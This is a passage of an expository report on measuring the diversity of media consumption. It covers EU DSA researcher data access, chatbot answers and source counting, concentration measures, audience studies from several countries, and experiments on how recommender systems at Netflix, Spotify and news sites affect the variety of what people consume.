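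Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaces some of this goodwill with a legal duty. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These risks include harm to media pluralism, so a study of exposure diversity could qualify.

*Public data.* Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask for data that is publicly accessible on a service. The European Commission (2025) lists the conditions, which include independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding and adequate data protection. The Commission has fined X for failing to comply with the act, and Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* describes how the Commission interpreted the duty to provide access in that decision. Charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, and a platform can't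 reject researchers just because they have no institutional affiliation or live outside the EU.

Companies still respond very differently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that platforms disagree even about which data is public. In other conference notes, Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about the same share.

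Public data can show which posts exist and how many likes they have received, but not which posts appeared in a given person's feed. A researcher who wants to compare what individuals saw with what they opened needs data that platforms keep private.

Article 40(4) covers access to private data for vetted researchers at research institutions. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on each application, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied that day for TikTok data connected with Romania's 2024 presidential election and was rejected in February 2026.

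In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi explain that their application failed on five of seven counts. For example, they had not justified the data and time frames well enough, and they had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case. They had prepared the application like a grant application, and concluded that they should have treated it as a legal procedure and involved university lawyers and security officers from the beginning.

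The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications for data access by 19 May. According to Bruns's notes, regulators had not approved any by mid-September.

Even with approval, researchers would find it difficult to reconstruct the whole diet of someone who uses four platforms, because they have to apply separately for each one. The act also gives nobody a right to repeat Park's study at the Courier, because an ordinary newspaper's app has far fewer than 45 million users. Repeating it would require the publisher's consent or readers who donate their data. Bruns reports that Weller advised combining DSA requests with data donations, scraping and whatever tools platforms still offer.

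### AI answers and the missing click

AI-generated answers undermine the assumption that people open what they consume. Suppose a resident of the invented town asks a chatbot why the council overpaid a builder. The chatbot searches the web and replies with ten statements and links to four local outlets. She reads the reply but opens none of the links. Counting her clicks would give zero sources, counting the links would give four, and counting the texts she read would give one, the chatbot's reply.

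Counting links is easy, but it treats every source as equally important. If seven of the ten statements came from the Courier and one from each of the other three outlets, the effective number of sources, calculated from the HHI, would be 1.9 instead of 4. To calculate this, the researcher has to trace every statement to its origin, and the links are an unreliable guide because a chatbot may link to a page it barely used or use a page without linking to it. The answer may also leave out a disagreement between its sources. If two of the outlets blamed the mayor and two blamed the builder, a summary that reports only "errors in the contract" draws on four sources but omits both viewpoints.

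The Pew Research Center's tracking of 900 American adults suggests that people rarely follow the links in Google's AI summaries. In March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to result pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, though 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The summaries may not explain the whole difference between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, and people may click less after those searches anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. A researcher with only click data would miss nearly all the contact these people had with the cited sources.

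Counting every displayed answer as read creates the opposite error. The topic counts from the *Washington Post* experiment described earlier combine displayed answers with opened articles, but some readers will have scrolled past the answers. Reporting the two separately would show how much of the increase in topics depends on assuming that people read the answers.

The choice matters even more for a whole audience. If all 1,000 residents got their news from one chatbot that cited all ten outlets equally, the HHI would be 0.1 by cited source. It would be 1 by author, because one company's system would have written everything they read. The HHI by author is relevant to someone worried about the power of a single intermediary, and the HHI by cited source to someone who wants to know whose reporting still reaches the public.

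The records needed to calculate either figure belong mainly to the company that runs the chatbot. In the EU, researchers now have a legal basis for requesting some of them. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the data access duty applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users. When ChatGPT answers without searching, it retrieves no pages to log. Its reply may still draw on newspaper articles from its training data, but nobody could tell from the log which newspapers they came from.

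## How varied people's consumption turns out to be

The invented town, where a varied supply doesn't lead to varied consumption, uses made-up numbers. Testing whether varied supply leads to varied consumption in a real market requires measuring both what was on offer and what people used, with the same categories for each. Researchers have done this for Dutch television and French books, with mixed results.

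### Supply and consumption in the same market

In the late 1980s, Dutch television was a public monopoly. Ten years later it was one of the most competitive markets in Europe. Viewers could choose from many more programmes, but the supply had become less diverse. They picked a varied mix from it, so what they watched was as diverse as it had been a decade earlier.

This can happen, for example, if channels that show 40 hours of drama, 30 of news and 30 of sport add another 100 hours, all drama. The HHI of the schedule would rise from 0.34 to 0.54, making supply much more concentrated. But viewers could still divide their evenings in the old proportions, because the channels would show as much news and sport as before.

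The Dutch experience may be unusual. In this period, free general-interest channels in eight European countries, including the Netherlands, mostly faced moderate competition, and they offered a diverse supply of programmes that matched what audiences wanted.

A study by the economists Françoise Benhamou and Stéphanie Peltier, reprinted in Galliand's *Publishing & Globalisation* (2011), measured variety, balance and disparity for both the French books published and those sold from 1990 to 2003. The number of new titles and editions rose by 53%, from just over 20,000 a year to nearly 31,000. Sales rose by only 20%, so the number of copies sold per new title fell by about a fifth.

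Benhamou and Peltier conclude that, measured by title, the variety supplied was much greater than the variety consumed. Sales totals are weak evidence for this because they don't show how many different titles people bought. The bestseller lists are more informative. Ten authors took 35% of the 260 places in the annual top twenties for novels between 1992 and 2004, while two thirds of the authors who made the lists appeared only once. The ten bestselling novels made up 36% of the sales of the top fifty in 2002 and 47% in 2004, though much of that increase came from *The Da Vinci Code*.

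Publishers also have a good reason to issue more titles than readers will take up. They can't predict which books will succeed, so they publish many and hope a few do. Some gap between supply and consumption is therefore normal and doesn't mean that readers are missing books they would have liked.

When the economists sorted the books by genre, the gap went the other way. These are the shares in 2003:

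| Genre | Share of titles published | Share of copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| School, university and reference | 36.9% | 24.7% |
| Literature and current affairs | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| Children's books and comics | 17.0% | 26.4% |
| Practical books | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| Religion, esoteric books and art | 8.4% | 4.3% |

The HHI was 0.250 for titles and 0.241 for sales, so purchases were slightly more balanced across genres than supply (4.1 effective genres against 4.0). But the mixes were quite different, and about 16% of sales would have to move to another genre to match the distribution of titles. The largest mismatch is in textbooks, where publishers issue many titles in the hope that schools will adopt one of them, and pupils don't choose which one.

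The difference was larger for languages. Between 1998 and 2003, about 90% of the literature published in France was originally in French, compared with less than two thirds of sales in samples of bestselling novels. Grouping books into French, English and everything else gives an effective number of about 1.2 languages for supply and 1.9 for bestsellers. But the top fifty novels made up only 19% of hardcover sales in 2003, so this compares a small part of what people bought with everything published. Most of the foreign bestsellers were translated from English, including American thrillers, and languages other than French and English made up only about 5% of bestseller sales.

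Consumption did not follow supply in either market, which supports the premise but not the stronger belief that audiences always consume less variety than the market offers. Both studies rely on totals for the whole audience, so the balanced sales of French books could come from households that each buy a bit of everything or households that each stick to one genre.

### Seven media repertoires in Norway

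Researchers can study how individuals combine sources by asking each person about every source they use. Moe and colleagues used a nationally representative 2017 web survey of 2,064 Norwegians over 15 to look for groups with similar media repertoires, the combinations of outlets that people regularly use.

The data consisted of 61 yes-or-no answers for each person: 13 about newspapers, eight about news sites, 11 about radio and podcasts, 25 about television and streaming, and four about social media. Most showed whether the person had used a particular brand in the past seven days. Multiple correspondence analysis then turned the answers into coordinates, with people who used the same brands placed close together. The main axis ran from heavy users of traditional television to users of streaming and social media. The second axis separated people who relied on national broadcasters and local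 media from those who favoured national and foreign newspapers, foreign channels and social media.

The researchers then grouped people by their positions on the first ten axes, using Ward's method. It begins by treating each person as a separate group. At each step it merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups, and it continues until everyone is in one group. The researcher decides where to stop. Four, seven and nine groups were all statistically acceptable here, and Moe and colleagues chose seven as a compromise between detail and ease of explanation. They named each group after its most characteristic media:

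| Group | Share of sample | Age | Education | Some of what they use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* and *Morgenbladet*, an intellectual weekly | 5% | Average 37 | High | 90% read a major regional paper, 63% international papers |
| CNN.com and Travel Channel | 4% | Average 56 | Fairly high | 74% watch a Norwegian 24-hour news channel |
| Netflix and Snapchat | 28% | Average 33 | Average | 82% read online news, 46% watch NRK1 |
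| Public service radio | 11% | About as old as the CNN group | Above average | 88% watch NRK1, 72% listen to the culture and news station P2 |
| Public service television | 26% | Middle-aged | Average | 94% watch TV2, 92% NRK1; 11% read national quality papers |
| Entertainment television I | 10% | Average 45 | Lower | 88% watch NRK1, 69% read tabloid news |
| Entertainment television II | 16% | Average 53 | Average | All watch NRK1 and TV2, 86% read tabloid news |

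NRK1 is the main channel of Norway's public broadcaster, and TV2 is a commercial channel with public service duties.

Age is related mainly to which medium people use. The two groups most interested in international news are both well educated, but the younger one gets it from websites and the older one from television. Education is more closely related to which sources people choose within a medium. The public service radio and public service television groups are similar in age and both watch a lot of NRK, but the radio group is better educated. It also listens to P2, and half of its members read a national quality newspaper every week. The two entertainment groups differ mainly in gender, with more women in the first and more men in the second.

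Moe and colleagues judge that four of the groups, which together make up 46% of the sample, have a robust choice of news providers. These are the *Guardian*, CNN, public service radio and public service television groups. The two entertainment groups have a weaker news profile, but they still regularly encounter news on NRK1. The researchers single out the Netflix and Snapchat group because its media use is less oriented towards news, it has fewer news providers and many of its members rely on free online news. They add that its members aren't avoiding news.

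The verdict on the public service television group is open to question. Only 45% of its members read VG, the leading tabloid, and 36% read a major regional paper. In the second entertainment group, everyone watches the same two main channels, 86% read tabloid news and 65% read a local paper. Counting news providers could easily put this group ahead of the public service group. Use of Netflix, Snapchat and the Travel Channel also helped determine the groups, so they reflect tastes in entertainment as well as news. Grouping people by news outlets alone might have produced different groups.

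The groups are also fairly loose. Differences between them account for only about 41% of the variation in people's positions, and the rest is within groups. The survey counts someone who leafed through a newspaper once in the week the same as someone who read it for an hour every day. It therefore gives a useful outline of who has access to which sources, but it can't show how varied anyone's reading was.

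One policy is unlikely to suit everybody. Newspaper subsidies might give the *Guardian* group more choice without reaching people who mainly use Netflix and Snapchat. The researchers think those people are easiest to reach through social media and YouTube.

### How many news sources people use

Tracking data can show how people divide their reading among sources, which the Norwegian survey did not record. In an influential early study, *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) analysed the web browsing of Americans who used Internet Explorer in spring 2013. Among about 50,000 regular readers of online news, 78% got most of their news from one publication, and 94% got most of it from one or two. The example of the Courier's readers is therefore more realistic than it looks, at least on the web.

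These were also the keenest readers. The researchers started with 1.2 million people and kept only the roughly 4% who had read at least ten news articles and two opinion pieces in three months. This was a low threshold, equivalent to about three news articles a month. The other 96% may have had other sources, since browser records miss television, radio and print.

More recent surveys suggest that many people combine several media. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 54% of Americans said they had used social media or video networks for news in the past week, 50% had used television, and 48% had used news websites or apps. These figures total 152%, so the average respondent used about one and a half of the three. But the number of media people use doesn't show how many news organisations they use. Someone who watches Fox News and reads its website uses two media but only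 one organisation, and someone who follows links on social media may read a dozen publishers through one medium.

Very few people use no news at all. Ofcom's surveys have found that well over nine in ten British adults follow it in some form, although surveys tend to overstate news use. People typically have several sources within reach but do most of their reading in one or two. Their consumption will look varied in a survey that counts outlets and narrow in tracking data that records each outlet's share of their reading, and both results can be correct.

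### One-sided diets

People who rely on one outlet may still hear more than one side. Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, combined Americans' web records from 2015 and 2016 with surveys of their politics to measure how far left or right each person's media diet leaned. Most people's diets were near the middle, whatever their party. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, an election year. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to heavily slanted sites.

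This is consistent with Flaxman and colleagues' findings, because a person who reads only one large mainstream site has a narrow but moderate diet. Such a reader would benefit from a second source if the first made a serious mistake, but is not in a partisan echo chamber.

The web records left open whether television was different. Muise and colleagues (2022) tracked both media in *Quantifying Partisan News Diets in Web and TV Audiences*, using American data from 2016 to 2019. By their definition, about 17% of Americans had politically segregated news diets on television, compared with about 4% online. Television viewers were also several times more likely to keep a partisan diet from one month to the next. So cable viewers do favour their own side more than web users do, and flattering survey answers do not fully explain the contrast between Prior's surveys and the browsing data.

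One-sided news diets seem to be rarer outside the United States. In *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers in Different Countries?* (2021), Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen used surveys from seven countries, including the United States, and estimated that about 5% of internet news users were in a partisan echo chamber. In every country, more people used no online news at all than were in such an echo chamber.

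All these percentages depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for a one-sided diet. A woman who gets 60% of her news from left-wing outlets, 30% from centrist ones and 10% from the right has a one-sided diet if the threshold is half, but not if it is three quarters. Researchers also score whole outlets rather than individual articles. Someone who opens only the football pages of a conservative newspaper therefore counts as a consumer of conservative news, which exaggerates the number of partisans. Someone who opens only the conservative columnists on a centrist site counts as moderate, which understates it.

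Republicans and Democrats can also differ widely in the news they use even if few people in either party have one-sided diets. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2025, 57% of Republicans said they regularly got news from Fox News, compared with 18% of Democrats. These figures don't show how many of those Republicans also watched something else and so might have heard the other side.

### Music and video

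Most music on streaming services is rarely played. Luminate, an entertainment data company, counted 184 million streaming tracks in 2023. Of these, 45.6 million had no plays that year, so catalogue coverage (the share of tracks played at least once) was about 75%. Some 158.6 million tracks, or 86% of the total, had 1,000 plays or fewer.

Even very adventurous listeners will leave most of a catalogue this large unplayed. Playing each of the remaining 25 million tracks once, at three minutes each, would take more than 140 years. The small share that listeners play is therefore not evidence that their tastes are narrow.

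Video services have smaller catalogues, but the same problem arises. Netflix published viewing figures for more than 18,000 titles for the first half of 2023, counting each season of a series separately. The ten most popular titles, less than 0.1% of the total, took about 5 billion of the nearly 100 billion hours viewed, so a Gini coefficient would suggest extreme inequality. But the most popular title, the thriller series *The Night Agent*, had less than 1% of the hours, and the HHI can't be higher than the largest share. By that measure, viewing was less concentrated than if 100 titles had shared it equally, and no title was dominant.

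Much of this spread comes from combining viewing from countries with different tastes. A Korean household and a Brazilian one may each watch three series with none in common, so the totals can't show how many titles the average customer watches.

A varied supply doesn't guarantee varied consumption, but making it cheap to explore seems to help. *Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) used individual records to follow people's listening across several music platforms before and after they took up streaming. New subscribers played much more music and a wider variety of it. The effect shrank over time but was still substantial after six months. Variety probably increased because subscribers can try an unfamiliar artist at no extra cost, whereas people who buy music have to pay each time they try something new.

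People's consumption can also stay narrow when the choice is wide and no software is steering them. The AbemaTV viewers whom Kakiuchi and colleagues studied could choose from about 13,000 programmes a month. Yet both early and late in the period, the entropy of their viewing was equivalent to spreading it evenly over only about one and a half of 20 programme clusters, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. The figure may exaggerate how narrow viewing was if a few clusters contained most of the programmes. The sample was also unusual, since only 891 of the 45,556 people who joined on the two days of the shogi matches watched often enough over the next few months to qualify for the analysis.

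### Too little variety or too little news

People often treat narrow news diets and news avoidance as one concern, but avoidance is mainly about the volume of news people consume, and volume and diversity can move in opposite directions. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. This increase doesn't establish that news diets became less diverse.

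In the invented town, Anna reads two articles a week, one in the Courier and one in the Herald, while Ben reads 40, all in the Courier. Anna's effective number of sources is 2 and Ben's is 1, so Anna's diet is more varied by source, but Ben almost certainly knows more about the town. Measures based on shares don't reflect how much people consume, and they can't be calculated for a person who consumes nothing.

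People who give up news can make a population look more diverse if the average leaves them out. Suppose half of a town's 1,000 adults read one source and the other half read four equally. The average effective number of sources is 2.5. If 250 of the single-source readers stop following news, the average for the remaining readers rises to 3, although nobody has started reading anything new. Counting the people who quit as zero gives 2.25. A study of news diets should report the number of people with little or no news separately, before it reports how varied everyone else's news is.

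The 40% figure is also a poor estimate of how many people get too little news. It counts anyone who sometimes avoids news, which could include a subscriber to four newspapers who skips reports about a war. People who avoided news gave reasons other than a lack of sources: 39% said news had a negative effect on their mood, 31% felt worn out by the amount of it, 30% thought there was too much coverage of war and conflict, and 20% felt there was nothing they could do with the information.

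A link to the Herald's account of the same story might help someone like Ben, who reads plenty from one newsroom, but it wouldn't help a person who has stopped reading because there is too much news, and could make matters worse. That person might prefer a short daily summary that comes to an end, or reporting that explains what readers can do about a problem. In *Diversity by Choice*, Hoffman, Lutz and colleagues (2015) argue on theoretical grounds that exposing people to random content is unpromising if they don't want to see it, and that explaining the benefits of variety might motivate them more.

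People who consume little news also need a different kind of outlet. Even if they won't look for news, they can come across it between other programmes, as many Norwegians in the entertainment television groups probably do on NRK1. But fewer than half of the younger Netflix and Snapchat group watch that channel. An eleventh newspaper would do little for this group, though it might help to put a few minutes of news in an app they already use.

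## What recommendation systems do to the variety people consume

The case for targeting consumption assumes that a service's design changes what people choose. Usage records alone aren't enough to test this, because a recommender shows people what it predicts they will like. If someone watches the crime dramas that a service recommends, the recommendation may have influenced the choice or merely predicted it.

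Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate these two possibilities at Netflix. They compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average customer is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Recommendations caused the rest, with 7% being the effect a recommendation would have on an average customer and 42% the extra effect it had on the people Netflix picked.

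These figures come from a statistical model, which the researchers checked against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed some customers more titles of a certain kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of the rest. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. The design of a recommendation system changes what people watch, but that doesn't establish whether it makes their viewing more or less varied.

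### Why recommenders favour popular items

Recommendation systems tend to suggest items that are already popular, even to people who would prefer something else. This popularity bias arises because the systems learn from past use, which provides much more data about popular items.

Suppose the Courier's app shows a story about the council to 1,000 people, 400 of whom open it, and a story about beekeeping to five people, two of whom open it. Both stories have a success rate of 40%, but the app can work out what kind of reader likes council stories from 400 openings and can learn almost nothing about who likes beekeeping from two. The council story is therefore the safer recommendation, even when a keen beekeeper opens the app. Recommending it brings in more openings for the council story and no new data about beekeeping.

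Personalisation can reduce this bias and still narrow what each person reads. Suppose an app shows four readers the same four articles, one each about politics, sport, science and crime, and everyone opens all four. The app then switches to personal lists, and each reader opens four articles about a different favourite topic. The group now reads 16 articles instead of four, so the HHI across articles falls from 0.25 to 0.06, but each person reads about only one topic instead of four.

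A recommender can also do the opposite, giving each person more variety and the group less. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) give the example of four people who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to the same two.

### The Netflix holdback experiment

The largest recent test examined what happens as a recommender improves. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for a control group and kept updating it for the other subscribers, a design companies call a holdback.

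The updates were routine. Engineers changed the design and training of the ranking models, the weight given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and the data fed into the models. They also added separate ranking models for particular parts of the interface. None of the changes set out to promote more or less popular titles. These were the results for subscribers with the updated system, compared with the control group:

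| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations, by title | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays, by title | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The updates reduced concentration modestly. If plays had originally been as concentrated as 100 equally popular titles, the updates would have raised that number to about 101, compared with about 106 for recommendations starting from the same level. Plays changed less, which makes sense because people can also search for a title or continue one they have already started.

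To see which titles gained, the researchers divided them into "superstars" (the most-played 5%), the "long tail" (the least-played half) and the "middle tail" (everything between). Both recommendations and plays shifted from superstars to the middle tail and hardly changed for the long tail.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each person has one title that would suit them best. The recommender identifies it with some probability and otherwise recommends a superstar. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, a superstar would suit 500 best, a middle-tail title 400 and a long-tail title 100. If the recommender correctly identifies half of the middle-tail group and a tenth of the long-tail group, it recommends 200 middle-tail titles, ten long-tail titles and 790 superstars. If better technology raises those success rates to 60% and 12%, it recommends 240 middle-tail titles, 12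 long-tail titles and 748 superstars. Middle-tail titles therefore gain 40 of the 42 recommendations that superstars lose. Long-tail titles gain little because few people like them best and they have too few viewers for the system to learn from.

Subscribers watched the titles that the updated system added. The number of titles they watched for at least 15 minutes rose by 1.3%, as did the numbers for 30 and 45 minutes (shorter titles counted if people finished them). But the proportion of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the proportion that got a thumbs-up, so the average title did not suit them better. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people added some marginal choices they would otherwise have skipped.

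The experiment measured the popularity of titles, not what kinds of titles people watched. Someone who plays 12 crime dramas instead of 10 has played more titles, but may not have watched a new kind of title. A fall in the HHI doesn't show whether documentaries, foreign films or unfamiliar viewpoints gained viewers. Netflix employed all six authors during the project, and it benefits from evidence that its recommender spreads viewing more widely. Outsiders can't easily check the result because they don't have the viewing records.

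### Replacing the Netflix recommender

The holdback compared two versions of an advanced system only weeks apart. To estimate the effect of replacing the system entirely, Zielnicki and colleagues used their model, which they had fitted to 35 days of viewing by two million American customers in early 2025. About 7,000 titles were available. They simulated three replacements and compared each with the current system:

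| Replacement | Chance of watching anything on a given day | HHI of viewing | Gini coefficient of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years ago, describes each person and each title with a short list of numbers and predicts how much the person will like the title from how well the two lists match. If viewing under Netflix's current system were as concentrated as viewing spread evenly over 100 titles, switching to matrix factorisation would reduce that number to about 73, and recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce it to about 70.

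With random recommendations it would be only 103, even though they give every title in the catalogue an equal chance. In this model, most of the concentration in Netflix viewing comes from what people want to watch, and the current recommender adds very little.

The list of popular titles raises the HHI by 42.5% but leaves the Gini coefficient almost unchanged, probably because most of the catalogue attracts few viewers under any system. A regulator who had only the Gini coefficient could miss the largest effect in the table.

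The figure for matrix factorisation may be too high, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version. They also assumed that people would trust bad recommendations as much as the current ones, so the real losses in viewing could be larger. Five of the six authors held a financial stake in Netflix, and the sixth had been a paid contractor there.

### Narrower listening and reading

Two earlier experiments looked at the kinds of content each person consumed, and both found that personalisation narrowed it.

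In April and May 2019, Spotify tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying customers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. Some got podcasts that a neural network had chosen using their music history and demographic details. Others got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

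Holtz and colleagues found that the personal lists increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed anything, those with personal lists listened to a less varied mix, with average entropy across 13 podcast categories 11.5% lower. But their mixes differed more from one another, by about 6% on the researchers' measure.

The 11.5% figure may partly reflect who listened, because the personal lists led some people to try podcasts who otherwise wouldn't have, and those people may have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and entropy still fell by 0.07 nats in that group.

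A bigger problem is that people played very few podcasts. Those who streamed only because of the personal list averaged about one and a half each, and the shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast. With so few podcasts per person, entropy depends heavily on how many category labels Spotify gave each one. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that personal lists match different people with different podcasts than that they confine each person to one category.

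The German experiment ran for longer and covered news. For *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021), Claussen, Peukert and Sen worked with a large news site from December 2017 to May 2018. They varied only the fourth article on the homepage. On each visit, the site randomly showed either the editor's choice, which was the same for everyone, or one of the roughly 80 articles on the page, moved up by an algorithm based on the reader's past clicks and on what other people were reading. The researchers could therefore compare the same person under both conditions.

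Readers clicked on the fourth article about 4% more often when the algorithm chose it. The advantage depended on how much the site knew about them. The editor did better with readers who had made up to three previous visits, and the algorithm did better after about five. By 50 visits, the algorithm's choices got 18.5% more clicks. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, when past behaviour was a poor guide to what people wanted to know.

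But variety fell. The HHI of the topics each person clicked in the fourth position was 6% higher with the algorithm, and the difference grew with repeated visits. People who read a narrow range of topics before the experiment read an even narrower range during it. Claussen and colleagues conclude that the recommendations drove people into a "rabbit hole". That is a strong description of a change in one position that received about 3% of the site's clicks. Unless reading elsewhere on the site changed too, the effect on anyone's whole news diet must have been small.

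A more recent newspaper experiment looked at the audience as a whole. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) studied about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* for 34 days from late November 2023. Editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand, and software ranked the rest by popularity, recency and how often people had clicked on them. For half the subscribers, each reader's predicted interest in an article also made up 20% of its ranking score.

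Personalisation spread the articles that subscribers saw more evenly over the paper's sections, reducing the Gini coefficient from 0.650 to 0.615. The coefficient for clicks fell much less, from 0.552 to 0.542, so, as at Netflix, what people consumed changed less than what the service showed them. People also found articles faster. On average, they saw 19.8 articles during the experiment instead of 22.5, but clicked on slightly more (11.9 instead of 11.8).

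These Gini coefficients describe all subscribers together, so they don't show whether any one person read more widely. The calculations also left out articles that editors placed by hand.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with those of an earlier experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar at an online retailer. Introducing recommendations there left each customer's purchases as varied as before or more so, but concentrated total sales on fewer products. That is the reverse of what happened at Spotify. Much of the conflict goes away when the comparisons are set out:

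| What people got | Compared with | Each person's consumption | The whole audience's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's updated recommender | The same recommender, frozen | 1.2% more titles | Less concentrated by title |
| Spotify's personal podcast list | Podcasts popular with similar people | Less varied by category | Larger differences between listeners |
| An algorithm's choice on the German news site | An editor's choice | Less varied by topic | Not reported |
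| *Aftenposten*'s partly personal ranking | A ranking led by popularity | Not reported | Slightly more even by section |
| The retailer's recommendations | No recommendations | As varied or more | More concentrated by product |

Different comparison groups probably explain why Spotify and the retailer got opposite results. A list of the most popular podcasts combines many people's tastes, so it is likely to cover more categories than any one listener would choose. Replacing it with a personal list narrows what that listener hears. The retailer's customers had no list to replace, so recommendations could introduce them to products they would not have found otherwise. But the retailer's software recommended products based on what other customers had bought, which favours products that already sell well, so many customers could have added the same few products to their purchases.

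The unit of measurement also matters. Netflix counted titles, whereas Spotify and the German site counted categories. A subscriber can play more titles from fewer genres, so Netflix could have found the same result even if each person's viewing had narrowed as listening did at Spotify. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether it did.

Aridor and colleagues argue that whether recommenders concentrate consumption depends on the maturity of the system, because a better system can identify who would like a moderately popular title and rely less on the hits. The simulated return to matrix factorisation supports this, although both pieces of evidence come from Netflix. The theory also requires a large catalogue, people with different tastes and enough data about moderately popular titles, so it may not apply to a small newspaper whose articles are out of date within a day.

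Better data may increase the variety of what the whole audience consumes while reducing the variety of what each person consumes. On the German site, as the algorithm collected more data about a reader, it attracted more clicks, and that reader's clicks in the fourth position became less varied. At Netflix, improved predictions moved viewing away from the biggest hits. Both could result from matching people more closely with what they already like. A company that said its recommender had made consumption more diverse and a critic who said it had narrowed people's choices could then both be right.

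### What simulated users can show

The experiments lasted between two weeks and about five months, but people often worry about what recommenders do over years, as recommendations and choices influence each other. Researchers can't easily give thousands of people different recommenders for that long, so some simulate users instead.

Yang and colleagues ran the shopping simulation mentioned earlier with about 4,900 customers for office products and 19,400 for toys. They based each simulated customer on a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender offered every customer five products and a language model picked one. The researchers then retrained the recommender on the new choices.

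Generative recommenders might narrow people's choices more than older systems do. An older system scores each product separately and recommends those with the highest scores. A generative recommender gives each product a sequence of codes, running roughly from broad distinctions to fine ones, and produces the sequence one code at a time, much as a language model produces words. If it starts to favour one broad code, each product that shares that code becomes more likely to be recommended.

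The variety of categories in customers' lists fell in almost every case, but generally fell less with the generative systems. Customers' lists for office products also stayed more distinct from one another with the generative systems. After 15 rounds, the average Jaccard similarity between two customers' lists was 0.22 and 0.14 for the two older systems, and 0.11 and 0.06 for the generative ones. Concentration across products, measured by the Gini coefficient, still generally rose for all four systems with both sets of products.

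In TIGER, one of the generative systems, variety fell mainly across broad product groups, which the first codes represent. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of office product recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Variety within each group fell much less. The largest version of OneRec, the other generative system, has 3 billion parameters and was still using 129 of 256 possible first codes for toys at the end, compared with 63 for a version with 0.5 billion.

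Simulated customers let researchers compare recommenders under identical conditions, which is hard to do with real people, but they can't show how narrow real people's consumption will become. Yang and colleagues did not check their customers' behaviour against that of real shoppers, and they ran each simulation only once. The simulated customers also had to pick one of the five products every time. Real people can search, ignore the list or leave, and in the news app that Park studied, only about 11% of clicks were on articles from that day's recommendations.

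A simulation's results also depend heavily on its assumptions. In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, recommenders based on past consumption drew everyone towards the same blockbusters, which made people more alike but barely changed the variety of what each person consumed. Spotify's listeners, by contrast, became less alike, and their listening became narrower. The simulation illustrates popularity bias well, but it is not a forecast for systems that have partly overcome that bias.

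### Recommenders built to diversify

Most of these systems were built to increase use, and any change in variety was a side effect. Several recent field tests deliberately added variety, so researchers can check whether people opened the added items.

*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) describes one of the larger tests, with about 400,000 users over ten days. A determinantal point process is a formula that scores a whole list instead of scoring each item separately. For two items with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity of s, the score is:

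q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose two concerts each have a quality of 1, and their similarity to each other is 0.9. Together they score 0.19. Replacing one of them with a play that has a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.2 to the other concert raises the score to 0.61. A more varied list can therefore score higher even if one of its items is slightly less suitable.

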